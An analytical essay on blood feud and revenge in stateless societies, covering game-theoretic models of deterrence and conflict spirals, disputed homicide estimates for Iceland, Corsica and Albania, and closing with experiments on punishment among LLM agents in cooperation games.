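Defenders of the system often point to how long it lasted. Kerekes and Williamson's *Discovering Law* describes Iceland as a place where competition led people to discover good rules, much as markets lead them to discover prices, and credits private institutions with enabling it to function successfully for more than 300 years. That record disproves the claim that such an order must collapse at once, but it is weaker evidence that the order was efficient. Posner's argument from survival assumed that inefficient societies lose wars to efficient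 ones, and for most of this period Iceland had no military rivals. Kerekes and Williamson cite Byock's point that it was so remote that it hardly had to think about defence.

The *hreppar*, the local units that looked after the poor, also fit awkwardly with a theory of competition. A farmer could change his chieftain, but once his farm had joined a *hreppr* it could not leave, and every household had to contribute. In return, he recovered half of his loss if disease killed more than a quarter of his herd, and he could claim for a fire in his living room, kitchen or pantry. The chieftaincies disappeared soon after 1262, but Iceland still had 162 *hreppar* in 1703, so if survival were proof of efficiency, the compulsory *hreppar* would count as more efficient than the competing chieftaincies.

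## When the threat of revenge deters and when it spirals

Icelandic chieftains gave up a good deal to keep their threats of revenge believable, but usually less than they would have lost by carrying them out. Suppose a herder wants his neighbour's well but knows that if he kills the neighbour, the man's three brothers will come after him. He leaves the well alone, the brothers stay at home, and a count of killings in the valley would not show that the threat had worked. *Blood Revenge in Civil War* quotes a Chechen clan leader who described the custom in this way. He said it was about people respecting each other and living side by side, and that "we would have all been dead by now" if it had been about tit-for-tat retaliation.

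If the herder kills the neighbour anyway, the brothers must decide whether to take revenge. Killing the herder will not bring the dead man back and may get one of them killed too, but their threat could have deterred him only if he expected them to carry it out. If they do kill him, his own kin face the same choice.

### Is revenge ever in the avenger's interest?

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster asked whether self-interest could explain revenge in *The Cement of Society* (1989) and "Norms of Revenge" (1990). An avenger gives something up or takes a risk to make someone suffer for a past wrong, but people who cared only about their own future would let the matter go.

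Elster argued that even if people act out of self-interest and talk about honour afterwards, such talk would be useless unless somebody took honour seriously. The Shala families who used competing interpretations of custom to justify killings, for example, needed neighbours who cared about the custom.

More plausibly, avengers fear what their neighbours will do if they hold back. A highland Albanian who lost his honour was socially dead, which may have been worse than the risk of being shot. But Elster asked why the neighbours would shun him, since they might lose a friend or a useful ally. If they do it only because others would otherwise shun them, somebody has to punish those others too if they fail to shun. Elster thought this chain had to end with people who punish without fearing punishment themselves.

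Many sociologists had thought that rational choice could not explain norms that require A to punish B for what B did to C. *The Evolution of Norms* presents a proof that such norms can emerge among rational people, and that groups need them to keep behaviour stable. Self-interest could therefore sustain a duty of revenge, though actual avengers may have had other motives. A man from Nikaj, for example, had no future of his own to protect when he refused absolution on his deathbed.

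Revenge can also benefit a family without the avenger calculating anything. Thrasher and Handfield (2018), in *Honor and Violence*, treat it as a costly signal. Outsiders cannot see directly how dangerous a family is to offend, so they judge by the risks its members have taken. The same theory allows a custom of revenge to persist after the signal has stopped being useful. It still has to answer Elster's question of how a benefit to the family keeps the custom going, because a custom does not survive just because it is useful. Deterrence, though, requires only that people expect revenge, whether the avenger acts from anger, shame or calculation.

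### Two ways to keep peace between groups

In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, Fearon and Laitin (1996) observed that neighbouring ethnic groups live in peace far more often than they fight on a large scale. They wanted to know how such groups stop a dispute between two people from spreading to everyone in both groups. They built a game in which members of two groups are repeatedly paired, sometimes with someone from their own group and sometimes with someone from the other.

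In a simplified version, two people meet repeatedly, and each time both choose whether to deal honestly or cheat, where cheating stands for any harm that benefits the person doing it. If both are honest, each gains 1. If one cheats, he gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. In a single meeting, cheating leaves a person better off whatever the other does, so people will be honest only if they care about later meetings. Suppose they value a gain in the next meeting nine-tenths as much as the same gain now.

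Members of a group know each other's past conduct. They can tell that a stranger belongs to the other group, but not which member he is or how he has behaved. They therefore cannot single out an offender from the other group and have to treat all its members alike.

Fearon and Laitin found two ways to keep people honest under these conditions. In a spiral equilibrium, everyone expects a single offence against an outsider to set the two groups against each other. After that, members of both groups cheat whenever they meet. Let g be the immediate gain from cheating an honest partner, p the share of meetings that are with outsiders, and d the value people place on the next round compared with this one. If the hostility would last for ever, people stay honest when

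g ≤ p × d / (1 − d).

In the example, g is 1, because the cheat gets 2 and the honest person gets 1. If one meeting in five is with an outsider, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 1.8. By cheating, a person would gain 1 but lose 1.8 from future dealings, so he stays honest. If only one meeting in ten is with an outsider, he would lose just 0.9, so he will cheat. Groups that rarely deal with each other have less to lose from a breakdown, which may be one reason the Nuer found it harder to keep the peace with distant sections than with neighbours.

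Under in-group policing, the victim's group does nothing, because it expects the offender's own group to find and punish him. Suppose the penalty is that if he meets one of his own people in the next round, that person may cheat him and he must put up with it. He then loses 1 when he would normally have gained 1, so the penalty, L, is 2. People stay honest when

g ≤ (1 − p) × d × L.

With the same numbers, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.44, again more than the gain of 1. The offender also has to accept the penalty. If he cheated back, he would save 1 now but face the penalty again in the next round, an expected loss of 1.44, so he accepts the penalty now.

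### What a single mistake costs

Both arrangements keep the peace as long as nobody makes a mistake, but they differ greatly when somebody cheats by accident or his partner wrongly believes he has cheated.

Suppose each group has 100 members. In a spiral equilibrium with permanent hostility, the mistake makes each of the 200 people lose an average of 0.2 per round from then on. Those losses have a present value of 1.8 per person, or 360 in total. Under in-group policing, the supposed offender can expect to lose 1.44 and someone in his own group can expect to gain 0.72 at his expense, so the two groups together can expect to lose 0.72.

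Even rare mistakes would eventually end a peace based on fear of a spiral. In each round, 20 of the 100 meetings are between members of different groups, and either person could make a mistake, so there are 40 chances for one. If one act in a thousand goes wrong, the peace will last about 25 rounds on average.

Hostility does not have to be permanent to deter people. With these numbers, an offender would lose slightly more than he gained after eight rounds of it, but not after seven. Limiting the hostility to eight rounds reduces the total loss caused by a mistake from 360 to about 205. But everyone has to know when the eight rounds are over, since a person who goes on cheating in the ninth will look like a new offender.

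In-group policing is clearly the better arrangement if groups can manage it, but the victim's side must trust people who have good reasons to protect the killer. The Fawakher, for example, let the killer's elders decide whether a death was an accident. In feuding societies, the possibility of revenge probably made such trust easier, because a section that let its killers off could expect trouble from the victims' kin.

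### Examples of each arrangement

Fearon and Laitin took historical examples from several of the feuding societies in which people feared a wider conflict, using Boehm on Montenegro, Hasluck on Albania and Miller on Iceland. They also used Elizabeth Colson's later work, *Tradition and Contract* (1974), in which she suggested that some communities look gentle because their members think their neighbours are dangerous and take care not to offend them.

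In-group policing is easier to see because it produces institutions. The Ottoman Empire let the religious leaders of its Christian and Jewish communities judge many matters among their own people. In Poland and later Russia, Jewish communities had a governing board, the *kahal*, which could fine or ban members whose conduct endangered the rest. Hausa traders in the Yoruba towns of Nigeria lived in their own quarters under their own chiefs, who had an interest in the traders' good reputation.

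These cases show that groups sometimes discipline members to keep peace with outsiders, but they are weaker evidence that groups can do so without a state. The Ottoman and Russian rulers could punish a whole community for disorder, and Nigeria had a colonial government when the Hausa quarters took shape. The leaders may have feared the ruler more than they feared the neighbours. Among the feuding societies, the closest parallel is the Albanian elders who burned the house of a man who had killed a member of his own tribe, but relatives often helped him rebuild.

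### Unequal groups and overlapping loyalties

Fearon and Laitin's basic model has two groups of the same size, and each person belongs to only one of them. Steven Wilson (2015), in *Social identity, cross-cutting cleavages, and explaining the breakdown of interethnic cooperation*, extended it to any number of groups of any size. (He is a political scientist, not the historian who wrote on Corsica.)

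Suppose a group of 20 lives beside a group of 180 and people meet at random. A member of the small group then meets outsiders about nine times in ten, compared with one in ten for a member of the large group. With the same payoffs as before, permanent hostility would make someone in the small group lose about 8.1 and someone in the large group only about 0.9. Fear of a spiral would therefore restrain the weaker side, while members of the stronger side could still gain by cheating. Evans-Pritchard's remark that a man from a small Nuer lineage had trouble getting compensation fits this well, although he explained it by the lineage's lack of fighting men.

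The small group would also find it hard to police its own members if it could punish them only through everyday dealings. They meet so seldom that an offender would lose an average of only 0.17 from the penalty described above. Real minorities usually have other ways to punish members, since they marry, worship and bury their dead together, and the *kahal* could exclude a man from all three.

Steven Wilson also modelled people as having several identities at once, such as a lineage, a village and a religion. Which one matters in a quarrel depends on the setting, and people cannot be sure of it beforehand. Suppose two men from the same village but different lineages fight over a goat. If everyone sees it as a village matter, the village can settle it and the lineages have no reason to retaliate. But if one man's relatives see it as an attack on their lineage, they may retaliate while the other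 side is still waiting for the village to act. Wilson analysed this uncertainty with a global game, a type of model in which people have slightly different information about their situation.

This makes Gluckman's thesis that divided loyalties encourage peace look less secure. Two hostile lineages that share a village have another way to handle a quarrel, but also something new to misunderstand. Larson (2016), in *Interethnic conflict and the potential dangers of cross-group ties*, reached a stronger result with a model of social networks in which certain ties between groups make peace strictly less likely. This result is a warning for development projects that try to prevent violence by building as many ties between groups as possible, and is consistent with the mixed evidence on marriage between hostile groups.

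### How fighting can end without a victory

Most long conflicts end, whereas in a permanent spiral nobody would have a reason to stop. In *Cycles of Conflict*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) built a model in which the same reasoning that starts a conflict eventually ends it.

Two groups take turns acting, with a new person acting each time. Each group is either ordinary or hostile. A hostile group always attacks, while a person in an ordinary group wants to be peaceful if the other side is peaceful and to fight if it is not. Before acting, a person sees only how the other side's last action looked. An attack never looks peaceful, but a peaceful act sometimes looks like an attack, either because someone misreads it or because a few hotheads attack whatever the rest of their group wants.

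Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the other group is hostile, and that one peaceful act in twenty looks like an attack. The first person to see an apparent attack has to weigh these two explanations. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the other group is hostile is now

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.69.

A person who wrongly believes the other side has attacked fights back. The next person on the other side sees a real attack, does not know that a misunderstanding prompted it, and attacks in turn.

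As time passes, an attack reveals less about the other side, because there have been more chances for a mistake to set off the fighting. If both groups are ordinary, the chance that at least one act has been misread by turn t is 1 − 0.95^t. A person who sees an attack at that point should put the chance that the other group is hostile at

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − 0.95^t)).

By the third turn the chance of hostility has fallen to 44 per cent. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, fighting is worth 0, and being peaceful towards someone who attacks is worth -1. Trying peace is worthwhile if the chance of hostility is below 47 per cent, so the third person tries it. If the other group is ordinary and reads the gesture correctly, peace returns until the next mistake.

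The result changes in a surprising way when mistakes are rarer.

| | One peaceful act in 20 misread | One in 100 misread |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other side is hostile, after an apparent attack in the first turn | 69% | 92% |
| Highest chance at which peace is worth trying | 47.4% | 49.5% |
| How often someone tries peace despite an attack | Every 3rd turn | Every 12th turn |

When mistakes are rare, an apparent attack is much stronger evidence of hostility, so people take longer to try peace again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that even if the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero, two ordinary groups still lose some of the benefit of peace. The loss, about 6 per cent with these payoffs, disappears only if the groups' initial suspicion of each other also shrinks towards zero.

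Conflicts also last longer when fighting is less painful, when peace is worth less, or when an unanswered peaceful gesture is more dangerous. An Albanian family in a stone tower could probably hold out longer than a herding family that had to get its animals to water. The basic pattern holds under several changes to the model. Someone still eventually tries peace if people remember several past attacks or a limited number of old grievances. If they do not know how many turns have passed, they try peace at random.

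Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrated their argument with civil wars, such as the one in Colombia that ended with a power-sharing agreement in 1957. They acknowledged that only empirical work could show whether people stop fighting for the reason they propose. In most of the feuds whose endings we know about, mediators instead came to the house, and the two sides argued about the dead and agreed on compensation.

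### What real feuds have that the models leave out

People in feuding societies usually knew much more about their enemies than people do in the models. In Fearon and Laitin's model, groups fight each other because their members cannot tell outsiders apart. But a Nuer or Albanian family normally knew who had killed its kinsman, so collective liability must have had other causes there. Corsican avengers could also recognise individuals, and they chose targets who had taken part in the quarrel.

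Feuding families also remembered more than the people in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. They kept count of their dead for generations, helped in Montenegro by the bloodstained shirt. Their disagreements were often about how to count, and more information about what happened would not necessarily have settled them.

In Fearon and Laitin's game, a person who has been cheated can make up the loss in later meetings, which is impossible for someone who has been killed. Killings also change the relative strength of the two sides, which neither model allows for. A family that has lost its best fighters may have to accept terms it would once have refused. Both models also leave out compensation in cattle or silver, which real families could use to make up for a death without causing another.

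The two models differ in why people attack. In Fearon and Laitin's game, a person gains by cheating someone who is honest, whereas in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's, ordinary people fight only because they expect the other side to fight. If people gained by attacking a peaceful neighbour, peace would collapse completely in the second model, because each person acts only once and never faces the consequences of a bad reputation. Feuds over pasture or stolen animals were partly about gain, and those over an insult or a misunderstood gesture had more to do with fear, though most feuds probably involved some of each.

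### Rules that contain mistakes

Despite these gaps, the models help explain why some rules of feud mattered more than others. A rule is valuable if it makes mistakes less likely or stops a mistake from spreading without removing the threat that deters people.

When a killer announces the killing, the victim's family does not have to act on suspicion, and the killer's own group learns whom to punish, which in-group policing requires. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that a group that discovered it had started a conflict itself would try peace at once, because it would know the other side's attacks were only a response.

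An announcement is especially useful where people live far apart. Fearon and Laitin assume that news of an offence reaches everyone who has to act on it. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Larson instead lets news travel through a fixed network of contacts, so some people may hear it late or never. *Informal Governance with Incomplete Networks* (2017), a paper on boomtowns of the American western frontier, shows that people at the edge of such a network can have so much to gain from misbehaving that cheating never stops. A shock can then push a cooperative group into a lasting decline. Icelanders lived on scattered farms, and a notice from the Law Rock reached people from all over the country at once.

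But knowing more clearly who did a killing can make things worse if nobody knows why he did it, because a killing that looks unambiguous is stronger evidence of hostility, as in the model with rarer mistakes. The announcement therefore had to be combined with ways of finding out how the killing happened. In Albania, respected men looked into possible accidents, and in Montenegro, a dying man customarily told his relatives how he had been wounded.

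Proportion also limits the damage. In *Revenge and Retaliation*, Fon and Parisi (2002) modelled two rules for victims, one under which retaliation matches the harm and one under which it is fixed in advance. If the fixed penalty for any injury is death, a man who has already wounded his enemy loses nothing more by killing him.

Small exaggerations also build up. If each side repays a fifth more than it has suffered, the sixth reprisal will be about three times as harmful as the original offence. Exact repayment stops that growth, but two families that always take one life for one can continue forever unless one of them accepts a death as settling the feud.

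A truce gives people time to find out what happened before they act on a mistake. Each side also learns about the other from whether it keeps the truce. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a single act that looks peaceful proves that the other group is not hostile, because a hostile group would never produce one. Keeping an Albanian *besa* was weaker evidence, because a family that still wanted blood might keep its word for a month to bring in the harvest. But a family that kept a truce when it could have killed showed that it could control its young men, which the other side needed to know before it agreed to a longer peace.

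A truce with a fixed end date avoids confusion about when fighting may resume. Ending a feud for good is harder, because each family has to believe it is over and know that the other believes it too. A ceremony in front of several hundred guests can establish this in a way that private forgiveness cannot. After Jovo Zec had lifted his father's rifle from Bojković's neck and called him a brother, any relative who attacked the Bojkovićes would have been starting a new quarrel, and everyone in the district would have known it. Nuer families never quite had that certainty, which may be why a bump at a dance could still start a fight between them.

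## How much violence feuding societies suffered

Rules that stop mistakes from spreading should save lives, but few feuding societies counted their dead, so we can rarely check whether the rules did so. The surviving figures range from about twice today's American murder rate to numbers so high that they would have left a district without men.

### Iceland

The best-known figure for Iceland comes from David Friedman's 1979 article. In 52 years of fighting before the Commonwealth ended, about 350 people died in battle or by execution. With a population of about 70,000, the rate was

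350 / (52 × 70,000) = 9.6 per 100,000 a year.

That was close to the American murder rate when Friedman wrote. The American rate has since roughly halved, to about 5 per 100,000 in 2024 by the FBI's count. Modern surgeons also save many people whose wounds would have killed them in the thirteenth century.

Friedman's figure leaves out deaths from ambushes, brawls, secret murders and beatings at home. If such deaths were as common as the recorded ones, the true rate was about 19. An error in the population estimate matters much less, since assuming 60,000 people would raise the original figure only to 11.2. The period is also a poor test of the feud system, because chieftains were by then fighting for whole regions and the old limits were failing.

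*Coercion, vengeance, feud and accommodation* (2012) is a better guide to ordinary killings. It estimates homicide rates from the contemporary sagas, which describe events much closer to their writers' own time than the family sagas do. The rates for the late twelfth century are comparable with estimates for the medieval European countryside, and Iceland was probably less violent than a reader of the sagas would suppose.

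Science News' *Big Viking families nurtured murder* gives a much higher figure, reporting that about 18 per cent of the men mentioned in the sagas were murdered. If everyone in Friedman's count was an adult man, and adult men made up a quarter of the population, a man's risk over 35 adult years would have been about 1.3 per cent. Even if the true number of killings was several times higher, the risk would still have been well below 18 per cent. The most likely reason for the difference is that saga writers had little cause to mention farmers who lived and died peacefully.

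The saga figures may still show who killed whom. Men from large families were the most likely killers, and they tended to kill men from small ones. Robin Dunbar, one of the researchers, thinks killers worked out beforehand whether they had enough relatives to take the risk. If so, fear of revenge protected large families much better than small ones, and an average rate for the island does not show the difference.

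Earlier scholars concentrated on how medieval Icelanders avoided or stopped blood vengeance. According to a review in H-Soz-Kult, Falk's *Violence and Risk in Medieval Iceland* (2021) argues that Icelanders also cultivated the risk of violence and used it to manage other dangers in political life. A chieftain could gain from being frightening without killing anyone, so a low death rate would not mean that people felt safe.

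### Corsica

The American public radio station KENW (2023) repeated an old claim that Corsican vendettas killed up to 900 people a year. The number seems to go back to a 1758 pamphlet by a priest named Salvini, who wanted to justify the Corsican revolt against Genoese rule. Salvini wrote that official registers showed 28,715 homicides in 32 years. In a population of 120,000 to 130,000, that would be more than 700 per 100,000 a year, and nearly every family would have lost or killed someone.

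Historians repeated the figure for more than two centuries. Serpentini (2003), in *La criminalité de sang en Corse sous la domination génoise*, found many of the registers in the Genoa archives. Each governor of Corsica had to report the island's homicides at the end of a two-year term, using lists from the provinces. Reports covering sixteen of the years between 1702 and 1720 record 946 violent deaths, of which 78 were accidents. The remaining 868 killings come to about 54 a year, or roughly 45 per 100,000 people.

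Serpentini suggests that the larger number could have come from a hasty reader who mistook the number of an entry for the number of murders, since some provincial clerks numbered every offence in one series. He thinks it more likely that Genoese officials exaggerated the killing to win support for a ban on firearms.

Forty-five per 100,000 is still a very high rate, but it includes more than feud killings. The registers list 253 of the 868 deaths as deliberate killings and 272 as the result of brawls. Another 57 of the dead were bandits, many of them killed under a Genoese rule that let people win a pardon for someone else by killing a bandit under the same sentence. The circumstances of the other 286 deaths are unknown. If half of those were deliberate, as Serpentini's reading of the records suggests, the rate of deliberate killing was about 20 per 100,000 a year. Only some of these killings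 were acts of vengeance, though some of the brawls may also have been part of feuds. Serpentini concludes that the records are too brief to show how many of the killings were due to vendetta.

Guns caused 71 per cent of the deaths for which the registers record a weapon. After Genoa banned firearms in 1715, violent deaths fell from an average of 139 in each two-year term to 53, while killings with knives, sticks and stones increased. Corsicans kept their ideas about honour. A society's death rate can therefore fall by more than half while its duty of revenge stays the same, so it is risky to use the rate to measure the effect of that duty.

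The nineteenth-century evidence differs in kind because Stephen Wilson counted feuds and compared Corsica's crime rates with those of mainland France. In a letter answering a reviewer, *Feuding, Conflict and Banditry in Nineteenth-Century Corsica* (1991), Wilson adds that serious feuds declined faster from the 1890s and that later ones were less likely to involve homicide. He also insists that courts and blood vengeance coexisted for long periods, and that elections could make feuds worse.

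### Northern Albania and Montenegro

In a history of Kosovo, Noel Malcolm reports two estimates of deaths from feuds at the end of Ottoman rule. Feuds caused an estimated 19 per cent of all adult male deaths in the northern Albanian mountains, and killed an estimated 600 people a year in a part of western Kosovo with 50,000 inhabitants.

The second estimate, 600 deaths a year among 50,000 people, or 1,200 per 100,000, cannot have been true for long. If a quarter of the population were adult men, and all the dead were among these 12,500, nearly 5 per cent of them would have died in feuds every year. Without boys growing up to replace them, half would have been dead in about fourteen years. The estimate may have treated an exceptional year as normal or included deaths in revolts.

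The first estimate is easier to believe. If 2.5 per cent of adult men died each year from all causes, a similar district would have lost about 310 men a year, some 60 of them to feud. Those feud deaths amount to about 120 per 100,000 of the whole population. But these figures depend on both the original estimate and my assumed death rate, and reliable Ottoman figures on mortality were scarce until late in the nineteenth century.

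Montenegro's best records, the peace settlements, cannot yield a rate at all, because they cover only the feuds that people settled.

Estimates of feud violence in modern Albania vary with the year and with which killings are counted. According to Mustafa and Young, some 73 per cent of the country's murders and violent deaths in 1997, when the state briefly collapsed, were classified as revenge killings. A revenge killing is not necessarily part of a feud between families, however. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2024) describes feuds as few and declining, affecting a very small minority, mostly in the north.

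| Place and period | What the figure rests on | Deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 52 years before the Commonwealth ended | Deaths in battle and executions only | 9.6 |
| Corsica, sixteen years between 1702 and 1720 | All killings in the governors' registers | About 45 |
| Corsica, 32 years before the gun ban | Salvini's pamphlet | More than 700 |
| Northern Albanian mountains, late Ottoman period | Estimated share of adult male deaths, converted to a rate | About 120 |
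| Part of western Kosovo, late Ottoman period | Estimate of 600 feud deaths a year | 1,200 |
| United States, 2024 | FBI count of murders | About 5 |

### Comparing many societies

Some researchers have looked for a pattern across many societies instead of counting the dead in one. Ericksen and Horton (1992) compared societies by whether custom treats vengeance by the victim's kin as legitimate. This measures approval of vengeance rather than how often it happens. Vengeance may be rare even where people approve of it, either because families usually accept payment or because fear of vengeance deters wrongdoing.

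In *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*, Cao, Enke and colleagues (2022) asked whether norms of revenge lead to more conflict. Because conflict also makes people vengeful, they started from herding, which depends largely on climate and terrain. Animals are easy to steal, so a herder gains from a reputation for hitting back. According to a well-known theory in psychology, this gives herding peoples a "culture of honor".

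Among 1,127 ethnic groups, those that traditionally relied more on herd animals for their living told more folk tales about violence and punishment. In a sample of 60 societies, which included the Gheg of northern Albania, herders also approved more of violence. This held for violence against other societies and against people elsewhere in their own society, but the link was weak and statistically insignificant for violence within the local community. Nuer and Bedouin attitudes to near and distant enemies followed much the same pattern.

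Cao and colleagues then matched the groups to about 7,000 present-day language groups and to a database of armed conflict from 1989 to 2016. Within the same country, language groups descended from herders had more conflicts and more deaths. The effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in herding went with an increase of about 0.1 standard deviations in conflict, measured on a logarithmic scale, or about 0.07 with more controls. In a survey of roughly 74,000 people in 75 countries, those from regions with a herding past were also slightly more willing to take revenge, and to punish unfairness even when doing so would harm them.

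This is good evidence that a herding past goes with both revenge and conflict, but weaker evidence that revenge causes the conflict, since herders may also fight more because their grazing land is harder to divide. The database only includes violence by organised armed groups or governments, so it would leave out the shooting of a killer by his victim's cousin. Above all, the study measures willingness to take revenge, not the truces, exemptions and payments that limit it. The Nuer, who were herders, had both the willingness to take revenge and these limits on it.

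For *Blood Revenge in Civil War*, researchers searched for reports of blood revenge in all 195 countries recognised by the United Nations, using terms in four languages. They counted a country as having the custom if they found at least one episode between 1971 and 2021, and 62 countries qualified. They then compared civil wars in these countries with those elsewhere.

Of 160 civil wars over about fifty years, 110 took place in the 62 countries with the custom. Wars there were eight times as likely to end in a stalemate. They were also deadlier, but the size of the difference is unclear because the article reports more than twice as many battle deaths in its introduction and one and a half times as many in its results section. In Asia and the Pacific, wars in countries with the custom killed fewer people than wars in countries without it.

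The 62 countries had 110 of the wars, or 69 per cent, but they also contain more than two-thirds of the world's people, so their share of wars was about the same as their share of population. A large country is more likely to have both a civil war in one place and a newspaper report of a revenge killing in another. The researchers could not tell which regions within a country had the custom. War may also cause the reports, because it gives people more deaths to avenge and brings in more journalists.

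The article's case studies better show how the custom could both spread and restrain violence. In Iraq in late 2003, American soldiers accidentally killed two girls, and mortar fire began to come from a previously quiet village nearby. The soldiers found a local mediator and paid blood money, and the firing stopped. But war often kills the elders who arrange such payments, or forces them to take sides. It also hides who did the killing. People then still feel bound to take revenge, but without the rules about whom to kill and how to stop. A Chechen militiaman described men who did not know which rebel had shot their brother and so killed the first one they met, whose own brothers then had to take revenge.

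### The missing comparison

Testing whether feud lowers violence would require comparing a feuding society with an otherwise identical one in the same period, equally poor, armed and unpoliced, but without the rules of feud. None of these studies makes that comparison, and it is rarely possible with historical cases. Feuding usually declines when a state grows stronger, and the state also brings courts, prisons and roads. Wilson thought outside markets and mass emigration did as much to change Corsica as any French policy.

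Comparisons within one country have a similar problem. In *Blood Feud and Its Impact on the Albanian Criminal*, Kopsaj (2016) found that the seven districts with the most feuding, out of Albania's 36, had higher crime rates between 1992 and 2012. Kopsaj infers that feuding contributes to crime, but also links feuding to the weakness of the state. Where the police are weak, people have more reason both to commit crimes and to avenge them. Cao and colleagues checked whether their result came mainly from peoples who historically had no state, and found that it did not. But that check concerns the distant past, and a remote district may have little government today even if its ancestors lived under a state.

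The hardest problem is that a killing which fear prevented leaves no record. Suppose N killings would occur in a valley where nobody took revenge. Fear of revenge prevents a share s of them. Each killing that does occur, including each revenge killing, has a chance q of leading to another. The expected number of deaths is then

N × (1 − s) / (1 − q).

The custom saves lives if and only if s, the share of killings it prevents, is greater than q, the chance that a killing is avenged.

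Suppose a valley would have had 10 killings without the custom of feud, and that q, the chance that a killing leads to a revenge killing, is one in three. If fear of revenge prevents six of the original killings, there are 6 deaths on average. If it prevents only one, there are 13.5. A third of the dead are victims of revenge in both cases, so a historian could use court records to estimate q roughly, but not s, the share of original killings that fear prevents.

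The formula also shows why compensation matters. A payment in cattle lowers q but keeps much of the threat's force, so a custom that turns most revenge into payment can save lives even if it deters only a modest share of killings. Where revenge was rare, as it was after most murders in nineteenth-century Corsica, it did not have to deter many killings to make up for the deaths it caused.

### What the counts rule out

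The largest figures can be discarded. No society could lose people to feuds for decades at the rate that Salvini's figure or the Kosovo estimate implies and still grow, as Corsica's population did from the end of the seventeenth century.

The counts are also evidence against the claim that a society without police must be far bloodier than its neighbours. Late twelfth-century Iceland had no executive, and its homicide rate seems to have been ordinary for the medieval countryside. But the counts don't suggest that feuding made life safe by modern standards. Even Friedman's incomplete count gives a rate nearly twice the present American rate, and early eighteenth-century Corsica's rate was about nine times as high.

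## Order among AI agents without a central enforcer

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Some agents will deal with each other in what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls open environments, where no central authority governs them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts conflict between agents among the dangers. Researchers can have agents play the same game with and without the option to punish. This is roughly the comparison that nobody can make for a Corsican valley, because its history can't be rerun without the custom of revenge.

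The agents in most of these experiments fine or boycott each other, or warn others. The results are therefore more relevant to private enforcement in general than to feud.

### Borrowing from Iceland

Two papers on AI take examples of stateless or weakly governed societies from Hadfield and Weingast. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that a norm becomes law when people can deliberately change it, whether or not officials enforce it. Without officials, people need their own reason to punish offenders, and the paper cites Iceland's private lawsuits as one way to give them one.

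*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on outlawry, which left punishment to anyone willing to carry it out. The paper suggests that AI agents might enforce obligations on each other in a similar way, partly from self-interest and partly because their roles required it. It credits outlawry with making legal systems robust without strong states, but this overstates how well outlawry worked in Iceland, where Einarr and Hvamm-Sturla, for example, both ignored their sentences of exile.

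### Paying to punish

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a giving game for twelve rounds. Each agent started with 10 units and never met the same partner twice. In each pair, one agent could give units to the other, which received double the amount. The giver could see how the partner had recently treated someone else. After each game, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. In one version, a giver could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the partner's.

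When punishment was available, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up richer on average, groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents much poorer, and groups of GPT-4o agents about the same. Gemini punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o in 1.65 per cent and Claude in 0.06 per cent. Claude's higher wealth and rare punishment are consistent with successful deterrence, but three of the five Claude groups had also learned to cooperate without punishment, and five runs are too few to separate the effect of the threat from chance.

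In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose, in each of fifteen rounds, between a group whose members could punish each other and one whose members could not. Each agent also chose how much of 20 tokens to put into its group's pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. In the group with punishment, each member then received 20 more tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing the others. A token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and a token spent on punishment took away three.

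| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed about as much as people did, but they almost never punished. The two models at the bottom of the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the single run with o3-mini on its high setting, agents earned on average 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would each have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The experiment changed the agents' names every round, so no agent could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular opponent.

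Two experiments from 2026 had AI agents play a game in groups of four, with ten rounds and 20 tokens a round. An agent could pay one token to remove three from another. In a similar game with people, the option to punish raised final contributions from about 3 tokens to 15, but neither experiment reproduced this increase with AI agents.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares play with and without punishment for nine models. Four of them had lower final contributions when punishment was allowed, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

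Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and found that punishment lowered final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. One reason may be that agents often punished the wrong target. In three of the six sizes, those who gave more received more punishment. Agents also showed almost no sign of retaliation, since those punished in one round were about as likely as others to punish in the next. The players never learned who had punished them, which made revenge harder, but a threat of feud would mean little among agents that did not retaliate.

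These were mostly small models, and their behaviour could depend on trivial details. In a different game, Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two choices in the instructions, and one model's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points.

Punishment worked much better with Avalon-M1, a model trained on rewards for the whole group. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), its agents contributed 94 to 97 per cent of their endowment throughout training when the game included a punishment stage. Without that stage, contributions reached 81 per cent, fell to 31 per cent fifty training steps later and only partly recovered. Perhaps agents have to learn to use punishment for the group's benefit, as people do while growing up.

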